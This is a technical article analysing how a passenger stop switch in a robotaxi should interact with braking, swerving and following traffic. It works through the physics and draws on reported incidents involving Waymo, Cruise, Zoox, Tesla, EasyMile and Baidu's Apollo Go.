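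NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 28 January. It covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system. NHTSA is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, including whether Waymo's cars keep to the speed limits there, and how the car responded after the impact. It has since asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, along with the car's speed and acceleration. The acceleration data would replace the assumed 7 m/s² with a measured figure, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

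The NTSB is separately investigating the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations. Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion by late November 2026, when *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* in The Straits Times mentioned both investigations but reported no outcome.

### A press should never weaken the braking

A stop switch can cause a collision if it replaces hard braking with gentler braking. For example, a passenger in a car travelling at 40 km/h might be uneasy about children on the pavement and already be reaching for the button when one steps out 15 m ahead. The ADS starts braking at 7 m/s² after 0.3 s, and the passenger presses the button half a second after that. By then the car has slowed to 27 km/h with 7 m left, and it is on course to stop almost 3 m short of the child. If the software treats the press as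 a new instruction and switches to an in-lane stop at 3 m/s², the car hits the child at about 14 km/h.

To prevent this, the vehicle can compare the deceleration the ADS commands with the deceleration the stop request requires, and apply the higher of the two. In the example, the car would keep braking at 7 m/s², and pressing the switch would not change the braking. The vehicle has to keep making this comparison until it has stopped. If the passenger presses the switch first and the child appears a second later, the ADS must be able to brake harder than the request requires. If the child runs clear and the ADS would otherwise release the brakes, the vehicle should still complete the stop the passenger asked for.

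This fits ISO's separation of collision avoidance from the minimal risk manoeuvre. The ADS may still have good reason to ease off the brakes, such as a lorry close behind, but pressing the stop switch should not cause it to do so.

### When the car needs to swerve

The ADS may be steering around the child when the passenger presses the stop switch. According to BGR, the software in these systems calculates how hard to brake or whether to steer clear, based on speed, grip and the movements of others. A stop request adds no information about which response would avoid the child.

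At higher speeds, a car can sometimes avoid a child by swerving when it could not stop in time. Moving 1.5 m sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.8 s. With a reaction time of 0.3 s, a car at 60 km/h travels 18 m before it has moved that far sideways, but needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If a child is standing 20 m ahead, the car can miss the child by swerving into a clear space, but if it only brakes, it hits the child at about 30 km/h. Near 40 km/h, swerving and braking need about the same distance, and below that speed braking needs less. These figures leave out the steering needed to straighten the car afterwards, so they make swerving look slightly better than it is.

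If the passenger presses the switch while the car is swerving to avoid the child, a forced straight stop would cancel the swerve. If the stop began halfway through the swerve, the car would be pointing out of its lane and might brake into oncoming traffic or a parked car. An in-lane stop would keep the steering active but could guide the car back into its original lane, where the child is. Either could happen even if the passenger has not seen the child, since they might press the switch at that moment to end the trip, or because the swerve frightened them.

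Leaving the steering to the ADS does not remove the conflict entirely, because steering and braking share the tyres' grip. The squares of the two accelerations add up, so if the tyres can provide 7 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 5 m/s², about 4.9 m/s² remains for braking. A request that forced the car to brake at 7 m/s² would leave no grip for steering. During a swerve, the rule of applying the higher deceleration therefore needs to be limited to the braking that the remaining grip allows. An in-lane stop at 3 m/s² would fit within that limit.

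In Santa Monica, swerving would have helped little. The girl came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it when it hit her. Steering right would have turned the car in the direction she was moving, and steering left would have taken it towards the queue. At 17 mph, braking also took less distance than swerving.

If swerving is the better choice, the ADS should finish the swerve before making the requested stop, which may delay the stop by a second or two. Similarly, under the European Commission's rules, an on-board operator may assist passengers and ask the ADS to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but the ADS continues to do all the driving, including the steering. The definition of an on-board operator does not specify whether a swerve already under way takes priority over the request.

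The drawback is that the ADS may be swerving to avoid something that is not there, and the passenger may have pressed the switch for that reason. Even then, cancelling the swerve halfway could leave the car across two lanes. A reasonable compromise is to delay the stop only until the current swerve ends, and to let the ADS postpone it again only if it detects a new hazard.

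## When does sudden braking hurt passengers or cause a collision from behind?

Sudden braking causes a collision from behind when the driver behind is too close or too slow to brake in time. It hurts people inside the vehicle mostly when they are standing, unbelted or not expecting it. Braking more gently reduces both risks, but the vehicle takes longer to stop, which matters if a passenger has pressed the switch because a child is in the road.

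### The gap a following driver needs

Suppose two vehicles are travelling at the same speed v, and the one in front brakes at a₁. The driver behind continues at v for a reaction time t and then brakes at a₂. To stop short of the vehicle in front, the follower needs a gap of at least

g = vt + v²/(2a₂) − v²/(2a₁)

which is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance.

In one example, two cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with the follower 1.0 s, or 13.9 m, behind the leader. The leader brakes suddenly, the follower starts braking 1.2 s later, and both brake at 7 m/s². Their braking distances are equal, so the follower needs a gap as long as the distance it travels before braking, which is 16.7 m. The actual gap is 2.8 m too short, so the follower hits the leader at about 22 km/h, roughly 0.3 s after the leader has stopped.

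If the leader brakes at only 4 m/s², the formula gives 6.3 m, which is slightly too little. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but in this case they are closest while both are still moving. The follower gains on the leader at first, then brakes harder and slows to the leader's speed, about 10 km/h, 2.8 s after the leader began to brake. By then the gap has shrunk by 6.7 m, and after that it widens. A driver who started 6.5 m behind would therefore hit the leader at a relative speed of about 4 km/h, even though the formula gives that driver enough room.

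The gap needed in such cases is

g = a₁a₂t²/(2(a₂ − a₁))

This applies when the follower brakes harder than the leader and their speeds become equal before the leader stops, that is, when a₂t/(a₂ − a₁) is less than v/a₁. Otherwise the first formula is correct.

With 13.9 m available, the following driver has about 7 m to spare when the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s². The driver is following too closely, but would hit the car only if it braked harder than about 5.8 m/s².

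### Faster roads, slower drivers and heavier vehicles

The table gives the gap that different following vehicles need at 50 km/h, based on assumed reaction times and decelerations. At that speed, a vehicle following 1.0 s behind has a gap of 13.9 m.

| Follower | Reaction time and braking | Leader brakes at 3 m/s² | Leader brakes at 4 m/s² | Leader brakes at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive car driver, dry road | 1.2 s, 7 m/s² | 3.8 m | 6.7 m | 16.7 m |
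| Distracted car driver, dry road | 2.5 s, 7 m/s² | 16.4 m | 24.4 m | 34.7 m |
| Attentive car driver, wet road | 1.2 s, 5 m/s² | 5.4 m | 11.9 m | 16.7 m, as the leader can manage only 5 m/s² too |
| Lorry, dry road | 1.5 s, 5 m/s² | 8.4 m | 16.0 m | 26.3 m |
| Motorcyclist who brakes cautiously, dry road | 1.2 s, 5 m/s² | 5.4 m | 11.9 m | 22.2 m |

Distraction makes the most difference. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², a driver who is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 s to react hits it at the full 50 km/h, before braking at all. The closing speed is about 34 km/h if the car ahead brakes at 4 m/s², and 16 km/h if it brakes at 3 m/s². The driver avoids a collision only if the car ahead brakes at 2.7 m/s² or less.

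A lorry's air brakes take time to build up pressure, so the table includes an extra 0.3 s for lorries. A lorry following 1.0 s behind can avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s², but not at 4 m/s². The lorry's weight also makes any collision worse. If a 20-tonne lorry runs into a 2-tonne car and the two move on together, the car's speed changes by about 90% of the closing speed, compared with 50% if another 2-tonne car hits it.

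A motorcyclist has no bodywork for protection, and may brake less hard than the tyres allow for fear of locking a wheel. Where riders filter between lanes of traffic, the gap to the vehicle ahead may also be much shorter than one second. At 50 km/h, a half-second gap is 6.9 m, which is enough for the cautious rider in the table if the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², but not if it brakes at 4 m/s².

Higher speed does not increase the gap needed for a gentle stop by much. Speed does not appear in the second formula, so an attentive driver needs 6.7 m behind a car braking at 4 m/s² at both 50 and 100 km/h, while a one-second gap is twice as long at 100 km/h. When both cars brake equally hard, the gap in seconds must be at least the reaction time, whatever the speed. A driver 1.0 s behind who takes 1.2 s to react is therefore too close at any speed, but the impact is harder at higher speeds. If both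 cars brake at 7 m/s², the closing speed at impact is about 17 km/h when they start at 30 km/h, and 30 km/h when they start at 100 km/h.

An in-lane stop at 3 or 4 m/s² is therefore much easier for the traffic behind to respond to than a stop at 7 m/s², and European rules also limit deceleration in ordinary minimal risk manoeuvres. However, the vehicle needs 24 m to stop at 4 m/s², compared with 14 m at 7 m/s².

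### Hard braking at Cruise and Zoox

The best evidence on sudden stops by driverless vehicles comes from cases where the automated driving system (ADS) braked on its own. A driver behind cannot tell whether the ADS or a passenger triggered the stop, so the consequences for following traffic should be similar.

When NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022, it knew of three crashes and two injuries (NHTSA, *Autonomous Driving System*, 2022). By the time it closed the investigation in August 2024, it had found that Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes. Four of them involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a car's protection, and resulted in injury (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System (ADS)*, 2024).

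NHTSA also analysed 7,632 hard-braking events, including every event that passed certain thresholds, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Many of those stops may have prevented a collision, so the ratio of crashes to hard-braking events, about 1 in 760, does not measure the risk of an unneeded stop.

Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles and updated their software. In its recall filing, it gave three possible reasons for unexpected braking. The automated driving system could wrongly predict the path of someone following closely, its sensors could become less precise because that person was so near, or it could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. In the first two cases, the car could brake because someone was close behind, when braking is most likely to cause a rear-end collision. If a vehicle monitors the traffic behind it to choose how to carry out a stop request, the safety of the stop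 depends on how accurate that monitoring is.

A Cruise spokesperson disagreed that a recall was necessary but said the company issued it to resolve the investigation and build trust, according to Silicon Republic's *Cruise recalls nearly 1,200 robotaxis to resolve US probe*. NHTSA accepted Cruise's data as showing less hard braking after the updates.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024) records that the Zoox investigation began in May 2024, after two motorcyclists ran into Zoox test vehicles and suffered minor injuries. Both vehicles had safety drivers on board. In Las Vegas on 24 April, a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake, when the ADS braked too hard for a cyclist to one side, according to Zoox. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes quickly approached another test vehicle from behind and crossed from its left to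 its right. The ADS wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

The second vehicle had just pulled away from a red light and was turning right. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Zoox's report to the regulator, gives its speed as 7 mph (11 km/h). If it was moving at that speed when it began to brake, it would have stopped in under half a second at 7 m/s² and in about one second at 3 m/s². Either way, it would have stopped before a rider who needs 1.2 s to react had started braking, and the gentler stop would have left less than an extra metre of room. At such low speeds, not stopping at all helps a close follower far more than stopping gently.

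By March 2025 NHTSA had attributed four collisions partly to Zoox's vehicles, three of them with injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles because of two faults. Claims Journal (2025) reported that one could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox told NHTSA that neither fault had occurred on its driverless test robotaxis, and that it considered neither a defect because the situations were rare and the harm slight. It had already updated the software by November 2024.

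All seven injury crashes that NHTSA counted at the two companies involved a vulnerable road user. These numbers are small, but they suggest that designers should worry about a motorcyclist following the vehicle at least as much as a lorry following it.

### Why Tesla's phantom braking led to no known collisions

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints of "phantom braking" in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, an estimated 695,000 vehicles. Drivers reported that their cars slowed for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. These are driver-assistance functions, so a person was in the driving seat and responsible for the car.

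After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's own data, but identified no collisions or injuries. It closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, according to its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). It noted that closing the case did not rule out a defect. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

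In the typical complaint, the vehicle lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed. A drop of 15 mph (24 km/h) in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². An attentive driver behind would lose less than 5 m of the gap to the vehicle ahead, and a distracted one who took 2.5 s to react would lose about 13 m. At 110 km/h a one-second gap is 31 m, so even the distracted driver would usually have had enough room.

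Tesla drivers also ended the braking themselves, typically by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely. A robotaxi passenger has no accelerator, and a requested stop leaves the vehicle standing in the lane unless it pulls over. The Tesla investigation is therefore reassuring about brief, moderate slowing on fast roads, but it provides no evidence about what happens after a car stops there.

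### Stopping for a cardboard box

An ADS can also stop for objects that are not in its way. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Irvine, tested three versions of the planning software that decides when a vehicle should drive on, change lanes or stop. The versions came from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.

The researchers' testing program, PlanFuzz, started from 11,912 simulated scenes in eight kinds of driving situation. It added ordinary objects, such as boxes and parked bicycles, only where they gave the vehicle no good reason to change its plan. Boxes could go beside the road, for example, but not directly ahead. After each trial, the program measured how close the software had come to abandoning its plan and used the result to choose the next arrangement. If the software did abandon its plan, the researchers had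 found a flaw.

Researchers found nine flaws. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In their demonstrations, boxes or bicycles entirely off the road made a vehicle stop on an empty road or in front of an empty junction.

A fragment of Apollo's code shows how this can happen. The software treats a lane as blocked unless there is room for the vehicle, whose width is set at 2.11 m, plus 0.4 m of clearance on each side. Suppose a lane is 2.7 m wide and a box stands 10 cm outside it on each side. The boxes are 2.9 m apart, which leaves 2.1 m after the software subtracts the two clearances. The vehicle is 1 cm too wide by this calculation, so it stops, whereas a human driver would slow down and drive through.

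Researcher Chen told Bell, who wrote about the work for the university, that a vehicle cannot tell whether somebody left an object by accident or on purpose. A prankster could therefore leave an object to stop cars on a motorway exit, where the drivers behind expect them to keep moving.

The study tested open-source software, mainly in simulation, and did not measure how often commercial robotaxis make this mistake. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites it as evidence that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects, which is a broader claim than the experiments support. Wan and colleagues mention a video of a Waymo car stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking the road. They suspect a planning fault because the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, but acknowledge that they cannot be sure.

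A passenger may well see that the boxes are harmless but can't use a stop switch to signal this to the ADS. The switch can only add unneeded stops to those the ADS already makes.

### Falls in low-speed shuttles

When a vehicle brakes, the people inside keep moving at their old speed until something slows them too. The belt slows a belted passenger, and friction at the feet, perhaps with the help of a handrail, slows someone standing.

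Standing passengers fall easily. If a person faces forwards with their feet together, their centre of mass is about 1 m above the floor and perhaps 12 cm behind their toes. They begin to tip over when the deceleration exceeds 9.8 × 0.12, or about 1.2 m/s², unless they take a step or hold on to something. An in-lane stop at 3 m/s² gives most following drivers enough time to respond, but it is more than twice the deceleration at which a standing passenger begins to tip.

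Sitting down helps, but passengers can still slip off a seat without a belt when the vehicle brakes suddenly. On 20 February 2020, the Linden LEAP, a driverless shuttle made by EasyMile, stopped suddenly from 7.1 mph (11.4 km/h) in Columbus, Ohio. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention, according to *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* by Smart Columbus, the city programme that ran the service.

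The cause of the stop was at first unclear, KSL reported, although the shuttle had an attendant on board. Smart Columbus (2020) later traced it to a slight deviation in the steering. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that EasyMile called the stop the safest response and said braking on subways and trams could be more abrupt. NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten US cities.

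The accounts do not give the deceleration, but a rough calculation shows how a passenger can slide off a seat at such a low speed. Suppose the shuttle braked at 5 m/s² and friction with the seat could slow the passenger at only 3 m/s². The shuttle would have stopped in 1.0 m and the passenger in 1.7 m, so she would have slid forwards about 70 cm, which is more than the depth of most seats. If the shuttle had braked at 3 m/s² or less, she would not have slid.

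Smart Columbus planned to add seat belts and give passengers more information before the shuttles returned to service, according to Mass Transit's *Slight deviation in steering caused February sudden stop incident of Linden LEAP* (2020). Smart Columbus also worked on reducing sudden stops but warned that it could not prevent them entirely, because small objects, weight distribution and road conditions could all make the shuttle brake. Seat belts were therefore the more dependable remedy, at least for seated passengers.

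Building up the braking gradually also helps because it gives people time to brace themselves. But a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h goes about 7 m further before stopping if it takes a second to reach full deceleration. That extra distance is acceptable when a passenger feels sick but far too long when a child is in the road.

### Injuries to test drivers

Robotaxi passengers sit in ordinary seats with belts, so injuries to the people who test the cars are more relevant. TechCrunch obtained workplace-safety data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and published its findings in September 2026, according to Engadget. At least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, followed sudden braking or swerving by Waymo and Zoox vehicles in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

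Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, most of them caused by hard braking, according to BGR. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for an unexplained reason. Another Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that its test driver was off work for 175 days, SlashGear reported.

It is unclear how close the children were or whether the car could have braked less hard. If they were in real danger, the stop was probably right despite the injury. An equally hard stop that wasn't needed could injure a passenger just as badly while protecting nobody. This is a reason not to make a stop switch brake as hard as the car can just because the passenger pressing it might be frightened.

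Some Zoox test drivers said their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. One employee described whole-system shutdowns that caused very abrupt braking, even at high speed. A stop switch with its own route to the brakes should instead slow the vehicle at a controlled rate when the ADS has failed but the road ahead is clear.

These injuries cannot be used to estimate an injury rate for passengers. Test drivers spend whole shifts in the cars, often with their hands near a steering wheel that may turn suddenly, and one driver's hand was injured when this happened. Gizmodo notes that some incidents happened in depots and that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles. OSHA's figures cover only employees, and are incomplete even for them because of the agency's reporting rules. The data do show that hard braking can cause a lasting injury without a collision,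 which a count of crashes would miss.

### What rear-end crash counts cannot show

A high number of rear-end collisions could mean that robotaxis brake too much, but it could equally mean that other drivers are at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and in which somebody was hurt or an airbag deployed. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

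Some of the struck vehicles had stopped for a good reason. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a collision in Miami in September 2025 describes a Zoox vehicle that had slowed to a stop to let an oncoming car turn. A person on an electric scooter entered the crosswalk against the light, swerved and brushed the rear corner of the vehicle, which gentler braking would not have prevented.

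An investigator can't distinguish such cases from sudden stops by the struck vehicle's recorded speed. In the worked example at the start, the leader had been standing still for 0.3 s when the follower hit it. A report might give its speed as zero, as it would for a car that had been waiting at a red light for a minute. To tell them apart, the investigator needs the struck vehicle's deceleration over the last few seconds, the distance and speed of the vehicle behind, and what the ADS was braking for.

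A gentler stop can prevent a rear-end collision even when the following driver is at fault. A driver 1.0 s behind at 50 km/h is too close and may well have to pay for the damage, but would have stopped safely if the vehicle ahead had braked at 4 m/s². A designer therefore needs to know whether a different stop would have avoided the crash, not just who broke the rules, which is the insurer's concern.

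The crash totals need cleaning before comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, removed about a quarter of the reported crashes from 2021 to 2024. Some were duplicates, and in others the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash occurred. Minor bumps are more likely to count as damage on a driverless car because they can break expensive sensors, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

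Even accurate crash counts can't be compared fairly without the number of miles driven. Waymo is the only large robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so ten crashes at Cruise and four at Zoox do not establish which company's cars braked more dangerously.

A sudden stop can also cause a collision between cars behind the robotaxi. For example, a robotaxi might lead a line of cars at 50 km/h, each 1.0 s behind the one in front, with drivers who all take 1.2 s to react to the brake lights directly ahead. If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the second car has to brake at 4.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it, the third at 5.2 and the fourth at 6.1. The fifth would need 7.4 m/s², which is more than the 7 m/s² it can manage, so it hits the fourth. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², the eighth car is the first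 to crash instead. Real drivers often look further ahead and leave uneven gaps, so this example can't reliably predict which car would crash. The robotaxi may be undamaged, and its operator may have no crash to report.

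## What can go wrong once the vehicle is standing in the road?

A vehicle that has stopped in a lane remains a hazard until it leaves or somebody closes the lane. The driver directly behind sees its brake lights come on and its speed fall, but drivers who arrive later have to work out that it is standing still in a lane where cars normally move, at least until a queue forms.

### Why drivers notice a stationary car late

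From far behind, a stationary car looks much like a moving one. The main clue that it has stopped is that its image grows faster as the driver approaches. If the car is W metres wide and D metres away, and the driver approaches at v m/s, the angle it fills in the driver's view grows by about Wv/D² radians per second.

Suppose the stopped car is 1.8 m wide and an approaching driver notices it growing in view once its angular width increases by 0.003 radians per second. This threshold is an assumption and will vary between people. At 110 km/h on a motorway, the driver notices the growth from 135 m away and needs 103 m to stop, with a reaction time of 1.2 s and braking at 7 m/s². That leaves 32 m, or about one second, to spare. The driver has 4.4 s to spare at 50 km/h and 6.7 s at 30 km/h. A two-second glance at a phone therefore leads to a collision on the motorway but not at the two lower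 speeds. On a wet motorway, with braking at 5 m/s², even an attentive driver has only 5 m to spare.

Hazard lights warn approaching drivers before they can notice the stopped car growing larger in their view, but a lorry in between can block the lights. If a van in front changes lane and reveals a stationary car 75 m ahead, a driver at 110 km/h who reacts in 1.2 s will hit it at just over 70 km/h. A bend or the top of a hill can also hide the car.

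The number of drivers who have to react depends on the traffic and on how long the vehicle stands there. In a motorway lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, 100 arrive in five minutes. At night there may be only eight, but with no queue to slow them, each arrives at full speed.

By day, the queue behind the stopped vehicle is also a hazard. If 4,500 vehicles an hour use three lanes and the two open lanes can carry only 3,600, a ten-minute stop holds up 150 vehicles. At 10 m per vehicle, they fill all three lanes for 500 m. Drivers joining the queue can't see the hazard lights at the front. After the lane reopens, the queue takes about another ten minutes to clear.

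### English roads with and without a hard shoulder

On England's motorways and main A-roads, collisions in which a moving vehicle ran into a stopped one made up 4.1% of injury collisions from 2020 to 2024 but caused 7.2% of deaths and serious injuries, according to National Highways' *2024 Road safety performance overview*. They caused about 1.8 times as many deaths and serious injuries per collision as other injury collisions.

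| Type of road | Injury collisions with stopped vehicles, per 100 million vehicle miles | People killed or seriously injured in them, per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional motorway, with a hard shoulder | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Controlled motorway, with a hard shoulder | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Motorway whose hard shoulder sometimes opens to traffic | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| All-lane-running motorway, with no hard shoulder | 0.22 | 0.13 |
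| Dual-carriageway A-road | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Single-carriageway A-road | 0.49 | 0.18 |

National Highways found strong evidence that the rate of collisions involving stopped vehicles is higher on all-lane-running motorways, which have no hard shoulder, than on conventional or controlled ones. It could not test deaths and serious injuries in the same way because past road safety data under-report serious injuries. When crashes between moving vehicles are included, the overall rate of people killed or seriously injured is lower on all-lane-running motorways, at 1.22 per 100 million vehicle miles, than on conventional ones, at 1.34.

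These figures probably leave out most crashes at the back of a queue. Rear-end shunts, which often involve traffic that has stopped briefly, made up 45% of all collisions in 2024. They tend to happen at lower speeds and cause milder injuries.

In National Highways data for 2020 to 2024, the rate of death or serious injury after a breakdown, per mile driven, is 1.9 times as high on motorways without a hard shoulder as on controlled motorways, and 1.3 times as high as on conventional ones. These rates do not give a driver's risk after a breakdown, because they take no account of how many vehicles broke down. The same limitation applies to the popular claim, found in Auto Express' *Smart motorways are safer unless your car breaks down*, that drivers are three times more likely to die or suffer serious injury after a breakdown on a motorway without a hard shoulder. That claim is based on National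 Highways data for 2017 to 2021, and the comparison seems to be with controlled motorways.

News reports in 2025 made another "three times" claim, that the breakdown rate on smart motorways, which have electronic traffic control, was nearly three times that on conventional motorways. National Highways' *Statistics in media reports are not a reliable indicator* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this: smart motorways have equipment that detects stopped vehicles, so more breakdowns are discovered.

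The risk per stop can only be estimated roughly. National Highways' *Smart motorways stocktake*, an earlier progress report, gives a figure of about 1,900 detected stops a month on all-lane-running motorways, or 22,800 a year. At 2024 traffic levels and the collision rates of 2023 and 2024, those roads would have 14 to 25 injury collisions with stopped vehicles a year, or one for every 900 to 1,600 detected stops. The risk in a live lane is probably higher, because the equipment also detects vehicles in emergency areas, the lay-bys that replace the hard shoulder.

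These motorways also have protections for a stopped vehicle that most roads lack. Radar detects the vehicle, control-room staff can show a red X above the lane, and cameras catch drivers who ignore the sign. In tests at 25 sites in 2025, the radar detected 85% of stopped vehicles and took 16.2 s on average to raise an alert, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). At 1,200 vehicles an hour, five drivers reach the stopped vehicle in that time. A traffic officer took 8 minutes 38 seconds on average to arrive in December 2025. At the same traffic flow, 173 vehicles would reach the stopped vehicle before the officer did if nobody closed the lane.

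A driverless vehicle could shorten this delay by reporting its position to the control room as it brakes. This could also alert the control room in the 15% of cases that the radar misses.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads all over Wuhan on a Tuesday evening. Traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., and videos showed cars standing on elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. A traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. TechRadar's *'I was stuck on the overpass with dump trucks all around me'* reports that Baidu had more than 500 driverless cars in the city.

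*The day the robotaxis froze* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports that some robotaxis stopped in the fast lane, with traffic passing on both sides. Other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries, and nobody has published a count of the collisions. It is also unclear whether the cars that were hit had their hazard lights on.

Lu Guanggu, a passenger interviewed in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), spent nearly two hours on a journey that normally takes 20 minutes. He said his car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road and customer service did not answer his calls. After half an hour, a recorded voice said the cause was a "network issue". He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system in the cabin responded.

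Other passengers had different experiences with the same button. One said the system cut off his emergency calls several times and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Courthouse News reported that another passenger read on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, waited, pressed SOS, was told help was coming, and finally got out without help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported that a passenger named Zhou got away when traffic police happened to pass, but still paid the full fare.

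Police blamed a "system failure" in their preliminary findings without elaborating. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, presents this as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping in place. This explanation fits what passengers saw, but it is not an official finding.

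If that account is right, the cars stopped in their lanes for a fault that did not prevent them from driving. Lu's car could evidently still move, since it later left the carriageway. A passenger's stop request might also leave a working vehicle standing in its lane if it can brake by itself but needs a distant server to start again. The commentary also describes a draft Chinese national standard, completed in June, that requires the automated driving system (ADS) to control the vehicle sensibly by itself when communications or remote assistance fail.

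Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April and was taking passengers again in three districts by 3 August. China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

No passenger asked for these stops, so the failure is not evidence of how often people would press a stop switch or how often they would be right to. Drivers approaching from behind faced the same hazard as they would from a requested in-lane stop. The shortage of help is less typical of requested stops, because a passenger who stops one car will usually not have to compete with 100 others for an operator's attention.

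### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Power failures in San Francisco on a Saturday shortly before Christmas left as many as 130,000 customers without electricity and put out the traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

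Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it moves. During a major power failure, the cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, the company said in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). However, staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars stood waiting for answers.

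Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park so it could bring the cars back in groups, according to Smart Cities Dive. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo announced the suspension of its service a little after 7 p.m. and had the cars back on the road by Sunday afternoon. The suspension lasted most of a day, but that is a poor guide to how long any one car blocked a street.

According to the Los Angeles Times, people had to move more than 60 of the cars out of the way, and some had been blocking first responders. Accounts of the evening describe traffic jams, not crashes. Gizmodo's *Getting stuck inside a glitching robotaxi is a whole new thing* (2026) points out that traffic near the dark junctions was moving slowly, unlike on Wuhan's highways.

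The main danger in San Francisco was to people elsewhere who were waiting for an ambulance or a fire engine. A stationary car can close a narrow street if there are parked cars on both sides. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo acknowledged at a later city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. This left the crews who most needed the cars moved waiting for Waymo to answer. Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its cars.

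San Francisco's transport and fire officials reported dozens of stationary robotaxis blocking traffic before California's regulator approved wider service, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to robotaxi companies about cars that obstruct ambulances.

These were system stops too, but passengers could cause a similar overload. In an earthquake, hundreds of frightened people might press their stop switches within a minute. If every car had to wait for an operator's permission to leave, stationary cars would fill the streets when rescue vehicles needed to get through. On an ordinary day, the operator would probably answer a single request before an ambulance came along.

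### What happened after "pull over" in Austin?

In 2025 Becky Navarro and her companions said their Waymo car had trapped them on the MoPac Expressway in Austin, Texas. According to IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street*, she said the car stopped suddenly and would not move or let them out while other drivers honked. In her TikTok video, the screen shows the message "please exit now" as she argues with a support agent. She claimed the doors unlocked only after she threatened to broadcast live.

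Waymo replied that the riders had pressed "pull over" and that the car had stopped at the side of a 30 mph (48 km/h) road with a pavement. They could have got out at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. The company denied that its staff had unlocked the door remotely.

Only Waymo says that anyone pressed the button. The two accounts also disagree about what kind of road the car was on, which could be checked in the vehicle's position log. The car may have been on a slower road beside the expressway, where the riders would still have heard fast traffic, but this is a guess.

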